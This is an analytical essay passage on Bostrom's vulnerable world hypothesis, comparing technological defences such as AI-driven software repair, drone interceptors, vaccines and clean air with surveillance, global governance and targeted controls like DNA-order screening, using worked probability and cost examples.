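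They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

expected usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The middle column of the table gives the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides find the same number. Extra effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who by then has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

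| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

The right-hand column drops their assumption that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. If the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds, each improvement in search tools helps the attacker, however good the tools already are. Their model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. But if both sides use similar AI tools and so find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table suggests.

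Some defences do not improve with scale. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, then on average two missiles in ten get through, or 20 in 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fill the air with enough interceptors to close every path, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might manage it because they can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain. They leave attacks with pathogens to later work.

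### Antidotes

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok uses Bostrom's urn to argue for faster progress. Some balls can change the colour of others. Very cheap vaccines, for example, might turn an engineered virus from a black ball into a grey one. Tabarrok thinks that if every black ball has at least one such antidote, people should draw many balls at once, because that makes the antidote more likely to come out before the black ball or with it.

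The gain from drawing more balls at once may be small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its only antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes out before the black ball half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it comes out before or with the black ball about 55 per cent of the time.

Tabarrok's argument about speed is stronger. Suppose an antidote arrives 20 years after the weapon, and each year until then carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster for the whole period is 67 per cent. If research goes twice as fast, the wait falls to 10 years and the chance rises to 82 per cent. The argument works only if faster research doesn't also raise the yearly danger, for example by making the weapon affordable to more people.

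Critics reply that discovering a defence is different from deploying it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while the protection has to work everywhere at all times. Tabarrok answers that a technology counts as an antidote only if it is cheap enough, so a virus costing $5 per infection might call for a vaccine costing $1 per dose. This makes his premise much harder to believe, because every black ball must now have an antidote that people can afford and put to use in time.

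In Clancy's calculations, whether faster science does more good than harm depends heavily on the worst outcomes. He used forecasts from a tournament in which specialists and generalists with good forecasting records debated long-run risks. The specialists' forecasts implied that the yearly risk of extinction from engineered pandemics would at some point reach about 0.023 per cent, over 140 times the generalists' figure. If the specialists are right, and the long-run future is worth more than a few hundred years of present human welfare, speeding up science does more harm than good. Clancy trusts the generalists more. He adds that faster science looks better if it ends the dangerous period sooner, and both groups expected the risk of engineered pandemics to fall in the second half of the century.

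### Getting the order right

Differential technological development, Bostrom's proposal to develop protective technologies before destructive ones, would avoid this gamble if it worked. Bostrom advises researchers not to work on laser isotope separation, which might make uranium easier to enrich, and to think twice before improving machines that synthesise DNA. He would rather they worked on monitoring disease outbreaks. Changing the order in which technologies appear could help even if every possible technology is bound to appear eventually.

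In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could sort technologies in this way. He thought useful and harmful techniques were so entangled that it was "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", and that any separation would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that several years of separation could be valuable if AI is about to transform what defenders can do. Tabarrok, who does not trust governments with the power to steer research, points out that a ban on laser enrichment would mostly stop companies that make fuel for power stations, because a secret weapons programme would ignore it.

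Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants protection that doesn't depend on a powerful authority. In *d/acc* (2025) he calls this decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Much like Hobbes, he expects a war of all against all where defence is hard, followed by rule by the strongest. He wants defence to be easy so that free societies can do without a protector who might abuse the role.

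Critics told Buterin that powerful AI might arrive within a few years, before anyone could build these defences. He found this the most compelling objection and partly accepted it. He suggested making the owners of hacked equipment liable for the damage, so that they would have a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

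Nielsen thinks neither Bostrom nor Buterin addresses who would pay for protection. Much protection is a public good: people benefit from it whether or not they contribute, so markets supply too little of it. One remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm its product does to others. Nielsen would consider such a tax on AI, but admits that it is hard to price harms that haven't happened yet or to account for the benefits a model brings to people who never paid for it.

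Some economic models give more reason for hope. Clancy describes work suggesting that people spend a larger share on safety as they grow richer, because further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. Governments also spend heavily after a shock, and scientists can redirect their research. About one in 20 to 25 scientific papers in 2020 concerned Covid-19. These responses help only if people survive the shock and can still prepare for the next one.

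### Repairing software with AI

Software should be one of the easiest things to defend, because a repair costs almost nothing to copy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding security flaws, so they could search their software before attackers had similar tools. It invited about 150 more in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The defenders had the kind of head start that Clancy's model assumes, though it lasted months rather than decades.

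They used it to find flaws quickly, including more than 10,000 serious ones by late May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes checking, reporting and repairing them as the new bottleneck. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), only 217 of the 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. A later count in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) shows a better repair rate of about 12 per cent, with 629 confirmed repairs for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects.

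These figures overstate the danger somewhat. Some findings are mistaken or trivial, and the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports. VulnCheck, a security company, knew of only two flaws from the project that attackers had used. But Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 problems in its own systems, and the contrast suggests that repairs go much faster when one organisation finds the flaws, owns the software and pays the staff. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports that many open-source projects have little reliable funding and that AI has given their maintainers more to review. This is a clear example of the undersupply Nielsen describes, since companies everywhere use the software and few pay to maintain it.

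AI can write repairs too, but about half of the AI repairs failed in research discussed in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). Even a good repair protects nobody until developers release it and users install it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) describes repairs that developers had added to a project's main code but not to the versions people were using. *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (InfoQ, 2026) reports an argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so such a gap may help attackers.

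Defenders are adapting. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). But the number of flaws isn't fixed, though Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed it was. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) warns that AI coding tools are also adding to the security work that developers have put off. For now, software looks more like the right-hand column of the table than the middle one.

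### Intercepting cheap drones

The main difficulty in defending against drones is the cost of each interception. Common estimates put an Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor missile at about $4 million. A defender who relied on Patriots would spend roughly 100 times as much as the attacker. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO aircraft shot down only a few of them.

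Ukraine has reduced the cost of interception by building interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and hits half the time, destroying a Shahed takes two on average. That comes to $6,000, far less than the Shahed costs. An attacker using $500 quadcopters still has the cost advantage. The defender also has to pay for radar and crews, and keep them ready wherever an attacker might strike.

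Warning time matters as much as money. By Israel's account, Iran launched more than 1,000 drones at it in June 2025, and almost none got through. Those drones had to fly for hours towards a small country with some of the world's best air defences. The drones that Israeli agents launched from inside Iran the same month gave Iranian defenders almost no warning. Cheap interceptors therefore help protect cities from long-range attacks, but they do much less to protect a crowd from an attacker a few streets away.

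### Vaccines and clean air

Vaccines are the slowest of these defences. For Covid-19, testing, manufacturing and distributing them took far longer than designing them. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

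The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be a great improvement, but a disease can spread widely in that time. If 100 people have it at the start and cases double every five days, more than 100 million will have caught it by day 100. If cases double every ten days, the total will be about 100,000. Slowing the spread therefore makes a vaccine much more useful.

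Clean indoor air can reduce infections without anyone knowing what the disease is. In a standard model of airborne infection, doubling the supply of clean air to a room roughly halves the amount of virus people breathe in, so a 10 per cent chance of catching the disease there would fall to about 5 per cent. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that air filters slow before anyone identifies it. Cheap air testers signal when to wear a mask, and the outbreak dies out within two months even though only 60 per cent of people follow the advice.

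Filters and ventilation already exist, so the obstacle is mostly money. A building's owner pays for them, but much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere whom the building's visitors would otherwise have infected. Governments could make up the difference, but they don't reliably fund defences against disease. In August 2025, for example, the US government began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Clean air also does little against diseases that spread by food, water or touch.

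### The fragile world

Defenders may also have more to protect. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilisation could become vulnerable without anyone inventing a black ball. He hypothesises that as technology develops, the systems people rely on will become so fragile that some shock will almost certainly cause complete collapse eventually. An attacker might then need only a modest weapon to cause such a collapse.

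A farm once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals. A modern farm may also need satellites, imported computer chips and distant servers. If a system needs all n of its parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ). If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system with three parts has about a 3 per cent chance of failing, and one with 100 parts has about a 63 per cent chance.

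If each of the 100 parts has an independent, equally reliable backup, the chance of failure drops to about 1 per cent. Manheim accepts that engineers have made computer networks robust in this way, but thinks they mostly prepare for the faults they expect. He says his argument would be refuted if, for instance, fragility became easy to spot or societies became rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity. Covid-19 is some evidence against near-term collapse, since world output fell by only about 3 per cent in 2020 and soon recovered.

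Defences can add to the fragility when everyone relies on the same one. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Software companies now have good reason to release fixes faster, but that leaves them less time to catch such mistakes.

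## Whether surveillance and global government would make people safer

Where defences are slow, expensive or easy to get around, the alternative is to stop attackers before they act. Wittes and Blum want states to watch people more closely and to cooperate more. Bostrom's two remedies, near-perfect preventive policing and much stronger global governance, go much further.

### Why milder remedies fall short

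Bostrom thinks halting all technological development would be both unrealistic and catastrophic, because he counts even scientific ideas and ways of organising people as technology. Giving up only the most dangerous lines of research is more realistic, but it helps only with dangers that someone has foreseen.

Changing people's motives doesn't promise much either, since Bostrom thinks even halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk only slightly. Reducing greed may also do little. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. Suppose half the world would do it for 1 per cent of their income, and a huge rise in altruism doubled that threshold to 2 per cent. The change would prevent disaster only if the action saved each person between 1 and 2 per cent.

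Secrecy is no more reliable, as the easy-nukes story showed. Governments mostly classify military and intelligence information, and a scientist can publish a paper elsewhere if one journal rejects it as too dangerous. Scientists' debate over whether to withhold bird flu research drew more attention to the results. Bostrom admits that this evidence is lopsided, since the public would never hear of a secret that scientists had kept successfully.

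The philosopher Müller (2006) makes the moral case for secrecy in *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*. He argues that if somebody found a way to kill all life on Earth at once, any use of it would be wrong, so spreading it would be wrong too. But he also calls the problems of enforcing such a rule online formidable, so his argument does little to answer Bostrom's doubts about whether secrecy would work.

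### The High-tech Panopticon

A panopticon is a prison where a guard can watch any inmate without being seen. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the video and can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how a government might use such a system.

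Surveillance of this kind addresses Type-1 vulnerabilities, where the danger comes from individuals and small groups, but it does little about states that have an incentive to strike first. Bostrom warns that it could make wars between states worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. He therefore also wants global governance strong enough to order every state to dismantle its most dangerous weapons and admit inspectors. This could be much narrower than a world government, because it would not have to control anything else.

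### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that if watching one person cost about $140 a year, watching everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. When he published this in 2019, the world had about 7.7 billion people, so the total would have been $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates, but 0.8 per cent at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, so his claim was true only at purchasing-power parity. For 8.2 billion people, the total would be $1.15 trillion, which is just under 1 per cent of world GDP in 2025 at market rates and about 0.6 per cent at purchasing-power parity.

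Market exchange rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing-power parity is better for the wages of local staff. By either measure, the world could afford the system, since it spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024. But poor countries could not pay their own share. Where output per person is $1,000 a year, $140 per person would take 14 per cent of output.

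The $140 figure is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate, and the actual cost would depend heavily on how often the software referred footage to a human. If it sent an officer one five-minute clip per person per week, reviewing them all would take about 18 million full-time officers. At $20,000 each, their salaries would use almost a third of the budget. Better AI could reduce the number of clips, and Bostrom expects savings on police, courts and prisons because many forms of crime would almost disappear.

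### False alarms

Even a test that sounds very accurate can flag almost entirely innocent people when plotters are rare. If one person in a million is plotting mass murder, there are 8,200 plotters among 8.2 billion people. A test that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would catch 8,118 plotters and flag about 8.2 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter caught.

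The table shows how the result changes with the number of plotters and the false-alarm rate.

| Plotters | False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,200 | 0.1% | 8.2 million | 1,000 |
| 8,200 | 0.01% | 820,000 | 100 |
| 82 | 0.1% | 8.2 million | 100,000 |
| 82 | 0.01% | 820,000 | 10,000 |

If the sceptics are right that hardly anyone wants mass destruction, false alarms outnumber the real ones by even more. The table also covers only one test per person. With daily testing and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per test, the average innocent person would come under suspicion about once every three years.

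Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. On these figures, that would mean jailing 820,000 innocent people. The world now has more than 11 million prisoners. He also mentions a policy of jailing anybody whose chance of attempting such an attack appears to be above 1 per cent. The test in the example isn't accurate enough to meet even that threshold, because a person it flags has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter.

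Police would not have to imprison everyone who was flagged. They could give those people a second, equally accurate test. If the two tests' mistakes were unrelated, about one innocent person would still be flagged for each plotter. But the mistakes would probably be related, since a microbiologist who works late with dangerous germs might look suspicious on both tests. Bostrom also suggests milder responses, such as keeping suspects away from certain equipment, or making only people on a list of concern wear the tags.

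The test also misses 82 plotters, and whether that matters depends on the weapon. In the earlier example with 0.8 expected successful attacks, stopping 99 per cent of them would cut the chance of at least one from 55 per cent to below 1 per cent. But if all 8,200 plotters could make a weapon and one attempt in ten succeeded, the 82 the test missed would still cause about eight disasters.

### Building the system in advance

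Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build a surveillance system after a specific danger appeared. He imagines a laboratory publishing a result one week and a blogger explaining the next week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. A reliable system would take many years to build, so states would need to have it in place already, though they could leave most of it switched off.

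He calls a system like this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government would find it ready to use. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that officials could activate only with a warrant. Sanchez wrote that even if officials obeyed the law for years, the cameras would be hard to get rid of and too powerful a tool if the wrong people took over.

Bostrom replies that engineers could design the system so that it works only when several independent bodies agree, and so that officials see only the information they need. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely, if it took the place of a worse one that a frightened government would otherwise rush into. He concedes that someone might subvert even a well-designed system, or that others might copy it without the safeguards.

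American history supports his fear of panic. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, and the government later relied on it to secretly collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014 a federal oversight board found no counterterrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. But the same history also gives reason to doubt safeguards, because the court that Congress had created in calmer times, in 1978, to supervise intelligence surveillance approved the programme.

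Whether a system of global surveillance and government is worth the risk depends on how likely it is to produce lasting tyranny and how likely civilisation is to be devastated without it. Nobody knows either probability. Suppose that the two outcomes would be equally bad and that the system had a 10 per cent chance of producing tyranny. To be worth building, it would have to cut the chance of devastation by more than 10 percentage points. Anyone who thinks that chance is only 5 per cent to begin with would conclude that the system is not worth building.

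### Whether the watchers are the greater danger

Tabarrok, who wants faster technological progress, thinks that a global surveillance state would probably make a catastrophe more likely. He points out that many of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that states inflicted on their own people. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million people, about 1 per cent of humanity and roughly 10,000 times as many as died on September 11. States have never killed close to 15 per cent of humanity, which is Bostrom's threshold, but they have come much nearer to it than terrorists have.

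A world government would have to stay in power to do its job, so Tabarrok expects it to crush dissent and look for scapegoats. He also expects it to suppress harmless inventions, because growth creates rivals, as when merchants and industrialists challenged Europe's landowners. It would want the most destructive weapons for itself, to stay ahead of rebels.

Tabarrok adds that a government able to solve a problem may choose not to. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the solution to a dangerous arms race "trivial", since the authority could forbid every state to use the weapon. Tabarrok replies that most governments could abolish wasteful farm subsidies tomorrow but keep them because a small, well-organised group benefits. Farm subsidies are weak evidence about how rulers would treat a disease that could kill them too, but better evidence about a surveillance state's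 everyday decisions, such as which research to ban and whom to watch.

Several commenters objected that Tabarrok was attacking a recommendation Bostrom never made. Tabarrok admitted to some careless wording, but pointed out that Bostrom, in his list of policy implications, wrote that general protection from such weapons "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The commenters are right that Bostrom was saying what protection would require, and that he leaves open whether the protection would justify the surveillance. But their objection doesn't address Tabarrok's main argument, which is that the system wouldn't protect people even if a black ball exists.

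One commenter replied to Tabarrok's argument about antidotes that a weapon is not a black ball if cheap vaccines could stop it. This is correct, but it makes Bostrom's conclusion depend heavily on how "black ball" is defined. The harder a weapon must be to defend against before it counts as a black ball, the less likely anyone will ever invent one.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are more concerned with who would decide what humanity needs protecting from. They fear that "a global security elite" would pass off the interests of powerful states as everyone's. They also think emergency measures suit threats, which are direct and close, better than risks, which are only possible future harms. A government can lift emergency measures when a threat has passed, but there will always be some risk of a black ball.

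Bostrom gives Hobson and Corry some grounds for concern when he says that one dominant superpower could provide the necessary global governance. They don't estimate how likely abuse of such power is, or compare it with the danger of doing nothing. Still, anyone proposing a remedy ought to count the harm it might do. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on human extinction, calls this danger "response risk".

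### Whether repression creates more attackers

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Red Guards beat Ye Wenjie's father to death in front of her during China's Cultural Revolution, and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. When an alien civilisation contacts her years later, she invites it to invade Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. Stricter surveillance could then create more such people, which would seem to justify still stricter surveillance.

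The idea is plausible, but a novel is not evidence for it, and the best-known real cases arose in democracies: Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, and Kaczynski and the group RISE in the United States. These cases are only weak evidence against the idea, because dictatorships may hide such plots or stop them early.

The better the surveillance works, the more attackers repression would have to create to cancel the benefit. Repression would have to multiply the number of attackers by 100 if surveillance stops 99 per cent of attacks, but only double it if surveillance stops half. Ćirković's argument is therefore strongest against mediocre surveillance, which a state would have for years while it built something better.

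Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures would become more drastic only as the danger grew. Ćirković accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world, but he wants governments to try other things first, including limiting the influence of totalitarian movements and helping radicalised people abandon their beliefs. These measures could reduce the number of attackers, but they would do nothing about accidents or the harm that ordinary people do for profit.

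### Surveillance under legal checks

Wittes and Blum start from the liberal version of Hobbes's bargain, in which people give up some liberty to make the rest worth having, but they deny that more security must mean less liberty. In Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance*, Wittes had already described liberty and security as a "hostile symbiosis", meaning that they depend on each other even though each can damage the other. People who are afraid to leave home are not free in any useful sense, and people are not secure if the police can arrest them at will.

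Blum and Wittes's first proposal, according to Kathryn Urban's review for American University, is to give the state more power to watch people. Blum told Harvard Law School that she was comfortable with surveillance "within bounds" if it protected her from "lots of Little Brothers", who are far less accountable than a democratic government. The bounds would include checks and balances and a ban on discrimination. The two also note that people willingly let credit card companies watch their spending to catch fraud, and that the least free countries are not the most secure.

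The comparison with credit cards is only partly convincing, because a customer can change banks, and a bank's mistake leads to a blocked payment rather than an arrest. The point about unfree countries shows that repression does not guarantee safety, though many of those countries are also poor or at war, which makes them less safe for other reasons.

Surveillance of this kind suits the moderate claim well. It would help the police catch blackmailers, hackers and people who buy suspicious quantities of explosives. It would probably miss a careful loner with no record and no accomplices, because officials would need a reason to investigate him and would have none. A state could survive missing him if he had a bomb, but perhaps not if he had a contagious pathogen.

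Nielsen asks whether a better-designed surveillance system could detect and stop catastrophic attacks while protecting privacy, civil liberties and most scientific research at least as well as today. He calls this goal "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

He is encouraged that technology companies have done much less harm than he would have predicted in 2000. Apple, he writes, knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen. He also thinks surveillance could be much improved, because most systems have had little outside oversight and no competition, and have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives.

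Cryptography can already limit what police learn from some searches. To find out which phones were near several crime scenes, police can compare encrypted lists and see only the numbers that appear on all of them. But that method works when a crime has already happened and the police know what to look for. Finding an unknown plotter means judging the behaviour of people who have done nothing yet, and encryption doesn't reduce the number of false alarms. Apple is also a doubtful model for a world government, since Apple can't imprison anyone and has to obey the courts, while a world government might control them.

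Nielsen has not designed such a system and says doing so would take extensive work. If it succeeded, it might protect against individual attackers as effectively as the Panopticon would, with less risk of tyranny. It would not protect people from states themselves, or from plotters in any country that refused to adopt it.

### Mapping dangerous technologies

Ćirković's other proposal is to identify dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. Strategy games often include a "tech tree", a chart that shows which inventions lead to which others. He wants researchers to build a real one, mark the branches that lead to danger, and steer away from them. This would provide the information needed for differential technological development. He compares the researchers to a car mechanic, who doesn't know every detail of every part but has a good idea of how the parts work together and which ones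 tend to fail.

The comparison with a mechanic makes the proposal look better than it is, because mechanics have seen thousands of broken cars and nobody has seen a black ball. Ćirković suggests combining expert surveys, patent analysis and statistical simulation, as researchers have done in the aerospace industry. These methods work best for technologies close to existing ones. For example, a panel of experts in early 1933 might well have agreed with Rutherford that atomic power was "moonshine".

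A good map of undiscovered weapons could also help attackers. Bostrom notes that research on risks can increase them by revealing dangerous information, and such a map would be among the most dangerous information. Governments might race to develop the weapons on it. The map would be most useful for preventing accidents and for slowing research whose dangers are visible years ahead, but it would not protect the world from dangers no one foresaw.

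### Controls on particular tools and materials

Governments can watch the few things a particular weapon requires instead of watching everyone. Bostrom suggests running background checks on some laboratory staff, tracking important biological materials and equipment, requiring suppliers to verify their customers, and giving whistleblowers better ways to report concerns.

Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Many large suppliers do so voluntarily. A US framework issued in 2024 required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, but it did not apply to people spending their own money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary.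 In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the European Union.

Rules for laboratories are stricter. American institutions that handle certain dangerous organisms must assess the staff who work with them, and federal agencies also vet those staff. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in this system. Countries do not coordinate their rules, so an attacker can look for a country with lax ones. The rules also focus on samples of organisms, though information and techniques are increasingly the greater danger.

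Targeted controls produce far fewer false alarms than monitoring everyone. If a million people order synthetic DNA and a check wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, suppliers have 1,000 innocent customers to follow up, compared with 8.2 million people in the earlier example. Most could show that their orders were legitimate by explaining their research, and nobody would have to wear a camera.

These controls protect against much less than the Panopticon would. Screening DNA orders does nothing about drones, computer attacks or wars between states, and would do nothing about easy nukes. It is also less effective against laboratories that can make their own DNA. But a parliament can pass a screening law in a year or two, and repeal it if it does more harm than good.
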